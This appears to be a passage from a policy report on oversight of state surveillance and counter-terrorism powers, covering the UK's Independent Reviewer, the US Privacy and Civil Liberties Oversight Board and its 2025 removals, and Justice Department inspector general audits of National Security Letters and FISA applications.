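Ministers invited expansion by asking Hall which powers to copy, since the most restrictive answer he could give was "none". His answer is also hard to reconcile with his later warning about immigration law. But state threats do have a reviewer. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Welcome to the Independent Reviewer's website* explains that in February 2024 Hall took on a second appointment, which covered the National Security Act 2023 and the border powers used against hostile states. His remit had grown along with the law. He wrote that this role and three special reports in the first half of 2025 had limited his work as a barrister.

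### What the government accepted

Hall made ten recommendations in his report on 2023. Mahmood (2025) answered them as Home Secretary in December 2025, in *Response to the 2023 annual report*. She accepted seven, accepted two in part and rejected one. She formally deferred none, although several acceptances promised only further work. The table sorts the ten recommendations by their likely effect on official powers, which involves some judgement.

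| Likely effect | Accepted | Partly accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widens powers | Consider a new offence covering computer programs designed to stir up racial or religious hatred | None | None |
| Narrows powers or adds safeguards | Ministers to meet about humanitarian aid; consult aid groups and banks on reform; clarify when officers who x-ray freight must leave a notice; consider how to stop phone seizures at ports becoming routine | Let judges decide whether to treat certain past offenders as terrorists after release | No new restrictions on terrorism suspects until funding for their legal challenges is certain |
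| Statistics and procedure | Publish sentence lengths again; consider better case management in Northern Ireland | Publish figures on searches and arrests of released terrorist offenders | None |

The one recommendation that would widen powers succeeded, as did four of the six that would narrow them or add safeguards. Those four were requests for ministers to meet, consult, clarify or consider. The other two would have limited what ministers could do, and neither succeeded in full. Mahmood agreed that a court should decide before police could use certain powers against the past offenders, but she kept a minister in charge of deciding whether to make them take lie detector tests. She refused to stop imposing new Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures, which restrict suspects whom the authorities can neither prosecute nor deport. The recommendation that would widen powers, by creating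 a new offence, was also only a request to consider legislation, so its success does not prove that ministers favour expansion.

Her update on earlier recommendations provides better evidence. She listed five that the government was carrying out through the Crime and Policing Bill, and four clearly favoured the authorities. They would remove a defence for trafficking victims from further terrorism offences, extend the ban on displaying support for proscribed groups into prisons, widen the related police power to seize articles, and change the weapons rules for suspects under special restrictions. The fifth, a diversion order for young people, offers an alternative to prosecution but is also a new form of control. A sixth recommendation, already complete, added a reference to prosecutors' guidance on aid work to an official information note. Mahmood chose which items to mention, so this is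 not a full record of Hall's influence, but most of the legal changes she listed favoured the authorities.

### Hall's closeness to government

CAGE's *Response to the National Security Strategy 2025 and its expansion of powers* lists Hall's state-threat proposals among the measures the strategy would adopt. CAGE is a campaign group that opposes much of Britain's counter-terrorism policy. Its list supports the criticism that the reviewer had become a source of government policy, as does Mahmood's letter, in which she thanked Hall for advising officials while they developed the counter-terrorism measures in the Crime and Policing Bill and for telling a parliamentary committee about the benefits of diversion orders. A reviewer who helps to design a power may find it harder to criticise that power later.

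Hall also attended almost every meeting of the official group that advises on proscription, and praised its debates. In his report on 2023, he wrote that he saw no evidence of officials applying terrorism law clumsily or heavy-handedly. He was aware of the danger of "becoming institutionalised", and said he took questions from journalists and radio callers partly to guard against it.

There is also good evidence that Hall was willing to disappoint ministers. In November 2023, during large marches about the war in Gaza, ministers wanted to tighten the law on glorifying terrorism. Hall advised that there was no need to change the law and "good reason for caution", according to Scottish Legal News' *UK government warned against extending law on glorifying terrorism*. In his paper for the government, *Terrorism and Protests* (2023), he observed that the definition of terrorism was wide enough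 to cover Nelson Mandela's actions against apartheid. After the Southport murders, the Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, questioned whether the law was adequate. Hall replied that the definition was "already wide" and that stretching it would increase the risk of mistakes and abuse, according to Nation.Cymru's *New offence over planning mass killings recommended in wake of Southport murders* (2025). The government left the definition alone both times.

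He consistently resisted changes to the definition of terrorism, which would have widened many powers at once, but supported specific new offences where he thought he had found a gap. This may well produce better law than a general expansion would, but it still expands the law. Ministers could also adopt the offences he proposed without accepting the limits he suggested elsewhere.

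## The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

Since 2004 the United States has had a five-member Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose job is similar to that of Britain's Independent Reviewer. It examines how counter-terrorism programmes affect privacy and other freedoms. Its advice helped to end the mass collection of Americans' telephone records in 2015. In 2024 Congress rejected its main recommendation on another programme, and in January 2025 President Trump removed so many members that the board lost its quorum.

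### What the statute provides

The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 recommended a privacy and civil liberties board because the government had gained so much power in response to the attacks. Congress created the board in 2004 but placed it inside the White House, with members who served "at the pleasure of the President". According to *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia on the later removal of board members, the White House made more than 200 changes to the board's first annual report, and one member, Lanny Davis, resigned over them.

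In August 2007 Congress rebuilt the board as an independent agency within the executive branch. Under the statute, 42 U.S.C. 2000ee, the Senate must confirm every member, each serves a six-year term, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Three members make a quorum, without which the board cannot do most of its work. Congress also deleted the provision that members serve at the President's pleasure, but it did not say that he needed a reason to dismiss one, and that omission became the central legal issue in 2025.

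Members may read classified records, but Congress chose not to let them issue subpoenas. A majority can only ask the Attorney General to subpoena someone outside the executive branch. The board must report at least twice a year and include the views of members who disagree. Members also have a statutory duty, which Britain's reviewer lacks, to advise on proposals to keep or enlarge a power, so they have a chance to object before an expansion happens.

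The new board started slowly because presidents and senators left its seats empty for years. Its first full-time chair, David Medine, took office only in May 2013, shortly before newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance.

### Bulk telephone records

Section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001 let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an authorised investigation. In 2006 the government persuaded the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, that the section also allowed the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect records of nearly every telephone call in the country. The records gave the numbers, time and length of each call but not what people said. Congress had never openly debated a national database of calls, so this was expansion by repurposing. The collection stayed secret until Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed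 it in June 2013.

An analyst with reasonable suspicion about one number could look up every number it had been in contact with, then the contacts of those numbers, then their contacts. The board calculated that if each number had 75 new contacts, the second step would reach 5,625 numbers and the third about 422,000.

On 23 January 2014 three of the five members concluded that section 215 did not authorise the programme. They gave four main reasons:

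- The records had no link to any particular FBI investigation when the NSA collected them.
- If every call record in the country is "relevant" to an investigation, the word sets no real limit.
- Phone companies had to supply new records every day as they created them, and nothing in the section provided for that.
- The section lets the FBI obtain records, but these went to the NSA.

The members also examined cases that officials had presented as successes. They found none in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. In one case it had arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect, but he had not been planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway. Officials could not easily dismiss this finding, because the members had seen the secret evidence, as Lord Carlile had when he reported on section 44.

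The two Republican members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, dissented. They considered the government's reading of the law reasonable because surveillance court judges had repeatedly approved it. They also objected to judging the programme mainly by the plots it had stopped. They argued that a search that finds no American contacts is also useful, because it lets investigators concentrate elsewhere. Both would have kept the programme with stronger safeguards.

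The board was one of several influences on what happened to the programme. In December 2013 a federal judge had ruled that it was probably unconstitutional, and a review group appointed by President Obama had advised the government to stop storing the records itself. On 17 January 2014, six days before the board published its report, Obama promised to end the programme in its existing form. The members had already briefed him on their conclusions. But he let the collection continue, and a year later the board pointed out that he could stop it at any time without Congress.

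A reform bill failed in the Senate in November 2014. In May 2015 a federal appeals court held that the collection was unlawful and, as the U.S. District Court notes, agreed with the board that the government's interpretation did not fit the text. Section 215 expired at the start of June. On 2 June Obama signed the USA FREEDOM Act, which left the records with the phone companies and required the NSA to get court approval before requesting records connected with a specific search term. The Act also created a panel of outside lawyers to advise the surveillance court, much as the board had recommended. Bulk collection ended that November.

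Congress would probably have changed the programme even without the board, given the leak, the court ruling and the expiry date. The board's most distinctive contribution was its finding on the programme's value, which made it much harder to argue that ending bulk collection would expose the country to attack.

### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, enacted in 2008, lets the NSA and other agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants and compel American companies to help. Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence certify the kinds of intelligence they want, and the surveillance court reviews the certifications and the rules for handling the data. When an American writes to a foreign target, the agencies collect that message too. Analysts can later search the stored data for an American's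 name, telephone number or email address.

In July 2014 the board found the core of the programme lawful and valuable. It thought some features, including searches for particular Americans, came close to breaching the Constitution, but most members asked only for tighter rules. Medine and Patricia Wald wanted a court to approve such searches.

Judges then used the report, the best public account of the programme, much as the House of Lords had used Carlile's. The U.S. District Court lists several appeals courts that relied on the board's public work in surveillance cases. In one case the judges said they had taken much of their description of section 702 procedures from the board because many of the procedures were still secret. The report also made the programme easier to defend. Two of the other courts on the list upheld convictions in cases involving section 702 surveillance.

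By 2023 there was more evidence of misuse. The FBI has acknowledged improper searches for people involved in the Capitol riot of January 2021 and for people arrested during the racial justice protests of 2020, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). Officers had repurposed data collected for foreign intelligence to look into domestic unrest.

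In September 2023 the board split three to two over section 702. The Democratic members, Sharon Bradford Franklin, Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc, agreed that it protected the country. But they found that officials had offered little evidence for the value of searching the collected data for Americans' communications, and recommended that the surveillance court approve each search, with some exceptions. The Republican members, Beth Williams and Richard DiZinno, agreed that the FBI needed reform but thought requiring court approval would slow investigators down and cause them to miss threats.

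The House came close to going further than the board's majority in April 2024, when an amendment to require a warrant failed on a 212–212 tie. Congress then renewed section 702 for two years, required FBI staff to get approval from a supervisor or lawyer before most searches for Americans, and banned most searches meant only to find evidence of a crime.

The same Act widened the programme. Until then the government could mainly compel telephone, internet, email and cloud companies to help. The surveillance court ruled in 2022 that one company fell outside the legal definition of a provider that must help, and the government asked Congress to extend the definition. It now includes almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exemptions for places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. Officials said they needed the change for one kind of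 company, but the text covers many more. Legislators debated this publicly, but the court's ruling was heavily redacted, so few people could judge how large the change was. The Act also let agencies use the data to vet foreigners seeking to travel to the United States.

FBI searches for Americans fell from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to Nextgov. The new law may explain part of the drop in 2024. However, the intelligence agencies' figures show a much larger fall, from nearly 3 million in 2021 to about 119,000 in 2022, after the FBI changed its search systems. That fall came before both the board's second report and the new law.

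### Why Congress followed the advice only once

| | Telephone records, 2015 | Section 702, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Board's vote on its main proposal | 3 to 2 | 3 to 2 |
| Majority's view of the programme's value | It had made no concrete difference to the cases they examined | It was valuable, but officials had shown little benefit from searches for Americans |
| Expiry date that forced a vote | Yes | Yes |
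| Courts | An appeals court had just ruled against the collection | Appeals courts had upheld the collection |
| White House | Obama wanted to end bulk collection | Biden opposed a warrant requirement |

Both times, the board was equally divided and Congress faced a deadline, so neither factor explains the difference. The board's finding on value probably mattered a great deal. Legislators could end bulk collection without giving up anything the board considered important, while in 2024 officials could quote the board on the importance of section 702. They could then argue that any delay in searching the data might be dangerous, and the board's majority had no strong evidence to the contrary because the agencies had provided so little information about what the searches achieved.

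Still, the finding on value was not enough by itself to end the collection in 2014, and it continued for another 22 months. The White House's position also mattered. Obama's officials supported a compromise that let the NSA keep using phone records, whereas Biden's lobbied against the warrant amendment. That amendment failed on a tie in the House, where one more vote in favor would have passed it, so the two cases differ less than their results suggest.

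### The removals of January 2025

On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump returned to office, a White House official emailed the three Democratic members and told them to resign within two days or lose their posts. The Record reported the following Monday that the President had removed them. Franklin, the chair, had been due to leave that week. Trump had nominated the other two, LeBlanc and Felten, in 2018. Because the fifth seat was already vacant, the removals left Williams as the only member.

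In Just Security's *“Fired” Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board*, LeBlanc listed the work that the board could no longer finish, including inquiries into facial recognition at airports and searches of travellers' phones at the border, and a new report on section 702 for the 2026 renewal debate. He also warned of consequences abroad, because the agreement that lets companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States relies partly on the board. The board had agreed to review how the government handles Europeans' complaints about surveillance.

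The agency stayed open. Rules that the full board adopted in October 2024 let its staff publish reports without a quorum, and in April 2026 they published one on section 702. According to Nextgov, the staff found the programme highly valuable and the recent reforms effective, and worried that the FBI was now searching for Americans too rarely and might miss threats. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called the document "a BethCLOB report". Beth Williams, who had dissented in 2023, published an article urging Congress to renew section 702.

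The staff have also criticised the government. PCLOB's *Events and Press* announces a later report that found the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigour and clarity. But the report's main complaint was about efficiency, since the process had little influence on how the FBI allocates resources. On section 702, the staff's emphasis was close to the administration's, and there were no other members to write a dissent.

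### The court case

LeBlanc and Felten sued in February 2025. On 21 May Judge Reggie Walton ruled that the President had removed them unlawfully. He accepted that the statute did not expressly limit removal, but inferred a limit from the board's structure and purpose. He ordered the government to treat both men as members.

The government appealed, and three D.C. Circuit judges suspended his order on 1 July. They explained in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) that Congress must use very clear language to restrict the President's power to remove officials. Courts have occasionally inferred a restriction, but only for bodies that decide cases as a court does, and the board only analyses and advises. On this view, the board's lack of power made its members easier to dismiss. The full appeals court declined on 18 July to reconsider the suspension, according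 to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*.

The two sides then disagreed about what Congress meant in 2007. The Justice Department found it "particularly implausible" that Congress would rewrite the statute and leave such a restriction to inference, according to MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025). MLex's *PCLOB members tell US appeals court Congress insulated board from presidential control* (2025) reports the former members' reply that Congress had introduced fixed terms and deleted the language that had members serve at the President's pleasure. The deletion is good evidence of what Congress wanted, but the government's point is also strong, because Congress had often explicitly protected members of other agencies and could have used the same wording. In October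 2025 the appeals court put the case on hold until the Supreme Court ruled on a case about another agency, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

### Trump v. Slaughter

That decision, *Trump v. Slaughter*, came on 29 June 2026. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, because her service did not fit his administration's priorities. A statute allowed the President to remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that this restriction was unconstitutional. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, so he must be free to dismiss the officials who use it on his behalf, and that voters can then hold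 him responsible for what those officials do.

The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case that had protected FTC commissioners, but kept the part of its reasoning that lets an agency be independent of the President if it "exercises no part of the executive power". The FTC clearly failed that test, since it makes binding rules, decides cases against businesses and sues them in court. Roberts declined to define executive power fully, but he cited an earlier ruling that powers of "an investigative and informative nature" may simply help Congress to legislate.

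The privacy board has a reasonable claim to this exception. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) highlights the Court's statement that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties. The board does not execute any such mandate, and it needs the Attorney General even to issue its subpoenas. In December 2025, before *Slaughter*, the appeals court had suggested that protection might survive for agencies with "purely advisory functions", according to the National Law Review.

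The main difficulty for the former members is that Congress put the board in the executive branch and that it advises the President as well as Congress. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to assist with its own work but may not "foist those agencies upon the President". A board that worked only for Congress would be safer. The former members also have to show that their statute restricts removal at all, and *Slaughter* does not help them there. If the judges find no restriction, the government wins and the constitutional issue never arises.

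The appeal was apparently still undecided in mid-November 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the court to side with the former members. Four days later, Birle (2026), in *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*, reported that an appeals panel was considering removals from two little-known government boards. The timing suggests the privacy board was one of the two boards.

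Even a victory would not restore the quorum. Felten's term ended in January 2025, and he could have stayed for at most one more year. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, so he could return, but he and Williams would still be one member short. The President could restore the quorum by appointing two more Republicans, since the party limit allows three. The board's announcements up to September 2026 mention no member except Williams.

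The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could use quorum rules to limit a president's control over agencies, because an agency without enough members cannot act. That could restrain a regulator, but it gives a president more control over a watchdog. A president who dislikes the privacy board's reports benefits when it cannot issue them, and the quorum rule let the president stop them by removing three members. Inspectors general can also be dismissed, but they do not need a quorum to publish an audit.

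### The lapse of section 702

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Congress extended it but let it lapse in June. Collection continued because certifications that the surveillance court has already approved stay valid until they expire, and the current one lasts until March 2027. When section 215 expired in 2015, the NSA had to switch off its bulk collection for several weeks, which put pressure on both sides to agree. The 2026 lapse created much less urgency.

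Legislators also lack an important piece of evidence, a recent surveillance court opinion that the government failed to declassify by its legal deadline. Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* on 24 September that the opinion was almost two weeks overdue. Baratta called it potentially damning and thought it could strengthen the case for reform. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, later sued over the delay, by which time the opinion was 72 days late, according to PPC Land's *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*. A full board could have asked to read the opinion and then told Congress, as far as secrecy allowed, whether it contained evidence of misuse.

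## Inspector general audits of National Security Letters and FISA applications

The privacy board studied whole surveillance programmes, while the Justice Department's inspector general, who audits the FBI and the department's other agencies, checked individual case files to see whether agents had followed the rules. In 2007 these checks showed that the FBI had misused one of its main powers, the National Security Letter, far more often than it had recorded. Later audits checked the FBI's applications to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in the same way.

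### Demands without a judge

A National Security Letter is a demand for customer records that the FBI can send to a telephone company, internet provider, bank or credit agency without court approval. The records show whom people called, which email accounts they hold and how they move their money, but not what they said or wrote. Most letters also forbid the company to tell the customer. This ban appeared in 97 percent of a random sample of 375 letters from 2006, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Use of National Security Letters* (2008). Customers who do not know about a demand cannot object to it, so complaints would rarely reveal misuse.

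Congress created the power to issue National Security Letters through exceptions to privacy laws. A 1978 Act gave bank customers advance notice when federal agencies wanted their records, and in 1986 Congress let the FBI skip the notice in foreign counter-intelligence cases. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of National Security Letters* (2007) describes five such provisions in four statutes. Congress passed one of them after the investigation of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had spied for Moscow.

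Until 2001, the FBI could use a National Security Letter to request a customer's records only if it had "specific and articulable facts" suggesting that the customer was a foreign power or its agent, and only a few senior officials at headquarters could sign the letter. *The FBI's Use of National Security Letters and Section 215 Requests* (Fine, 2007), a statement to Congress, describes how the Patriot Act of October 2001 loosened both conditions. The FBI now had to certify only that the records were relevant to an investigation of terrorism or spying, so it could ask about people it did not suspect, such as someone a suspect had telephoned. The heads of all 56 field offices could now sign letters. The Act also gave the FBI access to full credit reports in terrorism cases. It did not let the FBI investigate an American solely for speech or other activity that the First Amendment protects.

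This expansion by amendment had a rapid effect. The FBI made about 8,500 requests in 2000, 39,346 in 2003 and 56,507 in 2004. Official totals count requests rather than letters because one letter can ask about many telephone numbers. Nine letters in a single investigation accounted for 11,100 of the requests in 2004. The share of requests that came from investigations of Americans, including permanent residents, also rose from about 39 percent in 2003 to 57 percent in 2006.

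Congress renewed the Patriot Act in March 2006 through the USA PATRIOT Improvement and Reauthorization Act of 2005. Section 119 of the new law ordered the inspector general to audit National Security Letters for 2003 to 2006 and report on how the FBI used them, how useful they were, and any "improper or illegal use". The law ordered a similar audit of section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the government was about to use to collect telephone records in bulk.

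### What 77 files revealed

Glenn Fine, then the inspector general, sent teams to New York, Chicago, Philadelphia and San Francisco, four of the eight field offices that made the most requests. They examined 77 case files, some of which filled 20 or 30 boxes, and the 293 letters in them. They compared each letter with the statutes, the Attorney General's guidelines and the FBI's own policies.

The teams found 22 possible violations that the FBI had neither identified nor reported. In the same three years, FBI offices nationwide had reported only 26 to the FBI's lawyers. The FBI sent about 44,000 letters in terrorism and counter-intelligence cases over that period, so the reported rate was about one possible violation per 1,700 letters, compared with one per 13 in the sample.

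Some agents had sent letters after the authority for their investigation had lapsed. Others had asked for full credit reports in spying cases, although the law allowed this only in terrorism cases. In several cases, a telephone company sent records for a longer period than the FBI had requested, and nobody at the FBI noticed. Breaches of internal policy, such as a missing record of a supervisor's approval, were more common and appeared in 60 percent of the files. The FBI did not require staff to keep signed copies of the letters, which prevented a full audit.

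The files also showed that the official totals were wrong. Headquarters staff used a database of letters to prepare classified reports to Congress every six months. The auditors first compared the database with those reports and estimated that about 8,850 requests, or 6 percent, were missing from the database. They then compared it with the case files, which held 17 percent more letters and 22 percent more requests than the database showed for the same cases. Almost 4,600 requests were never reported to Congress because staff entered them too late for the report that covered them. Another 477 went unreported because of data entry mistakes, including zeros that a program filled in when nobody typed the number of requests. In March 2006 the FBI had admitted to Congress that delays had affected its figures, but not by how much.

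The department's first public report put the number of requests in 2005 at 9,254, about a fifth of the 47,221 that the auditors counted. Even an accurate report would have badly understated how widely the power was used, because Congress had not required the department to include requests about foreigners, requests for the name behind a telephone number or email account, or requests for full credit reports.

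### Testing the sample

Fine's teams chose their sample by judgement rather than at random. This let them concentrate on busy offices and include both open and closed cases, but it meant they could not project the result to every letter the FBI had sent. If they had drawn the 293 letters at random, sampling error would have put the true violation rate between roughly 4.5 and 10.5 percent. The actual uncertainty was larger because many letters came from the same files and the four big offices might not resemble the other 52.

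In March 2007 the FBI ran its own check, sending 170 inspectors to all 56 field offices for five days to examine a random 10 percent of the national security investigations active between 2003 and 2006.

| Check | What the reviewers examined | Choice of sample | Possible violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general, 2007 | 293 letters in 77 files at four field offices | By judgement | 22, a rate of 7.5 percent |
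| FBI inspectors, 2007 | 7,863 letters from 56 field offices | Random | At least 640, a rate of 9.43 percent |
| Inspector general's check of the FBI's work, 2008 | Files at three field offices that FBI inspectors had cleared | From the FBI's sample | 15 more that the inspectors had missed |

The larger study found a violation rate of 9.43 percent, higher than Fine's, and even that was probably too low, because the inspectors could not find the records that companies had sent in reply to 532 of the letters. Fine (2008), in *The FBI's Use of National Security Letters and Section 215 Orders*, calculated that there could have been as many as 6,400 violations over four years. Field offices had reported less than 2 percent of the violations that the inspectors found. Fine's small sample, chosen by judgement, had therefore given roughly the right answer about a system whose own reports were wrong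 by a factor of more than a hundred. That would matter to anyone with a small staff who audits companies' reports of computing power.

The FBI and the inspector general disagreed about what counted as a violation. FBI lawyers thought only 5 of Fine's 22 cases were serious enough to report to the President's Intelligence Oversight Board, the White House body that receives such reports. The FBI also reclassified some of its inspectors' findings as "administrative errors", a label the inspector general's office thought understated them. By the lawyers' standard, 7.5 percent overstates the rate of serious breaches, but they could apply that standard only to cases they had heard of, and the field offices had reported almost none of the violations.

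Reporting improved while Fine was still auditing the FBI. Staff reported 84 possible violations in 2006 alone, and he attributed much of the increase to the attention his audit had drawn. In 2008 and 2009 they reported 398, although compliance had improved by then. A rise in reported violations can therefore mean that oversight is working, and a very low number may only mean that nobody is checking for them.

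### Exigent letters

The most serious abuse involved demands for telephone records made without National Security Letters. After the attacks of September 2001, FBI agents in New York began asking telephone companies to provide records immediately, promising a subpoena later. The practice moved in 2003 to a headquarters unit, whose staff signed "exigent letters" stating that there was an emergency and that the FBI had already sent subpoena requests to prosecutors. Often there was no emergency, and in most cases nobody had requested a subpoena.

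Fine (2010), in *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of Exigent Letters and Other Informal Requests*, counted at least 722 exigent letters between March 2003 and November 2006, covering more than 2,000 telephone numbers. Three telephone companies had placed employees inside the FBI unit, where agents treated them as colleagues. One senior official compared the arrangement to having a cash machine in the living room. The employees sometimes drafted the letters and gave them to agents to sign. Agents also requested records for at least 3,500 numbers by email, in conversation and on post-it notes. Company staff sometimes gave agents what both sides called "sneak peeks", describing a customer's records or letting agents read them on the screen.

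Some of the requests had nothing to do with terrorism or spying. The FBI used sneak peeks in fugitive cases and investigations of leaks to the press. In one leak case it obtained reporters' telephone records with an exigent letter and kept them in a database for more than three years, until Fine's staff discovered that the FBI had no right to them. The emergency practice spread to journalists and fugitives by habit, without any official deciding to extend it.

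The requests left so few records that Fine could not establish how many there had been, and his staff had to reconstruct the practice largely from interviews, emails and surviving letters. Counting National Security Letters could not have revealed the practice, and sampling them would not have been enough, because an auditor who samples only the official forms will miss people who do not use them.

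FBI lawyers learned of the exigent letters in late 2004 but did not stop them, and later approved their continued use in a revised form. In 2006, after Fine began asking questions, FBI officials issued 11 "blanket" letters to cover records they already had, some of them for more than three years. The law does not allow approval after the fact. The FBI banned exigent letters only after the March 2007 audit, and no adverse court ruling or change of government could also explain the ban, so Fine has a much stronger claim to have ended a practice than Carlile had with section 44.

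### The FBI's response

The FBI accepted all of Fine's recommendations in 2007. Its defenders could cite his conclusion that agents had not set out to break the law. He blamed carelessness, confusion and poor training, and said the FBI could have obtained the same records properly in most cases, but he also called the misuse "widespread and serious". The exigent letters are harder to excuse as confusion, since the staff who signed them knew that nobody had requested a subpoena. Some told Fine they had inherited the practice, and others said they thought somebody else had approved it.

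The FBI trained its staff, moved telephone company employees out of its offices and set up a compliance office. It also built a computer system that issued a letter only after a lawyer and a supervisor had approved it. It reviewed the records it had obtained improperly and deleted those for nearly 20 percent of the telephone numbers in the exigent and blanket letters.

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of National Security Letters* (2014) found substantial improvement in letters from 2008 and 2009 and attributed most of it to the computer system. By then the FBI and the department had fully carried out 31 of the 41 recommendations from the three earlier reports, according to the office's summary. But the FBI's figures still differed from those it had sent to Congress, and it argued that complete accuracy would be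 an undue burden. The FBI also blacked out kinds of information that earlier public reports had included, over the inspector general's objection. The report appeared in August 2014, more than four and a half years after the last letters it examined.

The inquiry into how officials had broken the rules for obtaining telephone records also led the FBI to argue that those rules were narrower than previously assumed. After reading a draft of the 2010 report, the FBI claimed for the first time that it could lawfully have obtained some of the records without any legal process or emergency, if the companies gave them voluntarily. The department's legal office agreed that this was possible in certain circumstances. The FBI said it did not plan to use the full extent of this authority, but Fine warned that it lacked the safeguards Congress had attached to the letters.

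### Applications to the surveillance court

Fine's staff also checked 37 applications to the surveillance court that involved telephone numbers from exigent letters or informal requests, and found five misstatements in four sworn declarations. FBI staff had told the judges that records came from National Security Letters when the bureau had obtained them in other ways. The department considered the errors immaterial but notified the court.

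An application under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, or FISA, asks the court to approve surveillance of a particular person or a search of their property. It must show probable cause that the person is a foreign power or its agent. An FBI agent swears to the facts. The judge normally hears only the government's side, and the target usually never finds out. Since 2001 the FBI has therefore required agents to keep a "Woods file", named after the FBI lawyer who devised it, with a document to support every factual statement in the application.

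In December 2019 Michael Horowitz, who had succeeded Fine, published a review of four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. He identified 17 significant errors and omissions, seven in the first application and ten more in the three renewals. For example, the FBI had not told the court that Page had earlier been an approved contact of another US agency and had given it information about Russian intelligence officers. Horowitz found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had led to the decision to investigate, but he said the agents had not satisfactorily explained the errors. An FBI lawyer later pleaded guilty to altering an email about Page's relationship with the other agency.

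Republicans emphasised the errors, and Democrats emphasised the finding about bias. The review could not show whether the FBI treated other targets the same way, because it covered a single, politically charged case. Horowitz therefore had his staff examine the Woods files for 29 other applications, all concerning Americans, from eight field offices. In March 2020 he reported that the FBI could not find four of the files. The other 25 all contained apparent errors or unsupported statements, about 20 each on average.

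Those figures suggested that the problem went well beyond Page, but the auditors had checked only whether each file supported its application, and a statement can be true even if its supporting document is missing. In his full audit of September 2021, Horowitz reported that the department and the FBI had since identified 209 errors in the 29 applications and classed four as material, meaning that they might have affected the court's decision. He also reported that Woods files were missing or incomplete for roughly 180 of more than 7,000 applications since 2015.

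The two reviews used different methods, so the four material errors found in 29 applications are not directly comparable to the 17 significant ones found in the four applications concerning Page. For the Page applications, Horowitz's staff compared what the FBI told the court with everything the investigators knew, which let them find facts that agents had left out. The later review relied on Woods files, which contain support for the statements in an application but don't show what it omits. This quicker method let the auditors cover more cases, but it missed the kind of error that had mattered most with Page.

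No statute ordered these reviews. Horowitz opened the first after requests from the Attorney General and members of Congress, and the second because of what he had found in the first. Without the Page case, probably no one would have opened the other 29 files. The reviews still had a considerable effect. Within days of the Page report, the surveillance court publicly ordered the FBI to explain how it would make its applications accurate, and the FBI's director announced more than 40 corrective steps. In 2024 Congress changed the court's procedures and added new criminal and civil penalties, changes that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) summarises in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026).

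### What the audits could not settle

The audits covered whether the FBI had obeyed the rules. Congress had not told the inspector general to consider whether the FBI should be able to demand records without a judge's approval, and the audits did not address that. The relevance test adopted in 2001 is still in force. In 2015 the USA FREEDOM Act required each letter to name a specific person, account or similar identifier, but that change was part of the reaction to the Snowden leaks.

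Congress had asked how useful the letters were, but the auditors could not give a firm answer. The FBI did not label information from the letters once it had entered the databases, so nobody could count how often it had led to a prosecution or reached another agency. The auditors relied on examples and on interviews with FBI staff, who described the letters as "indispensable" and "our bread and butter". Agents are well placed to know which tools help them, but they also have an interest in keeping them. The privacy board's finding on telephone records carried more weight because its members could check officials' success stories case by case.

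A compliance audit judges conduct against the accepted reading of the law, so it is poorly suited to catching the repurposing of a law when the government and a secret court have already approved it. In 2008 Fine told Congress that his office had found no illegal use of section 215 orders in 2006. Yet that year the surveillance court first approved the bulk telephone collection under section 215 that an appeals court later held unlawful.

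The audits did little to reduce the FBI's use of National Security Letters, though agents came to follow the rules more carefully. The FBI averaged about 48,000 requests a year from 2003 to 2006 and about 37,000 from 2007 to 2009. A few FBI employees told the auditors that closer scrutiny had led agents to use other methods where they could. But the total rose again to 54,935 in 2010 and was 46,648 in 2011. Some internet companies did more to narrow the power in 2009, when they stopped supplying records of email activity because they believed the statute did not let the FBI compel them to.

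ODNI now publishes annual counts, which show about 13,900 letters with 63,000 requests in 2019 and about 9,700 letters with 25,000 requests in 2020. The drop was partly due to chance and circumstance, since a few letters with long lists of numbers can distort a year's total, as they did in 2004, and 2020 was the first year of the pandemic. Both years' request totals were still well above the 8,500 of 2000.

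### The removals of 2025

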